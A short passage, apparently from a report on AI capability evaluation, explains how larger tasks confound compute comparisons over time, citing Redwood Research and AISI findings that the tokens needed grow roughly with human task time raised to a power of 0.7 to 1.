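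Task size also confounds comparisons over time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that computation may increase because systems use more of it on the same task, or because they now complete larger tasks. AISI's results suggest that the second effect is substantial. Across cybersecurity and software tasks, the tokens needed for success grew roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long would therefore need about five to ten times as many tokens, even if the model works no more slowly or carefully than before.
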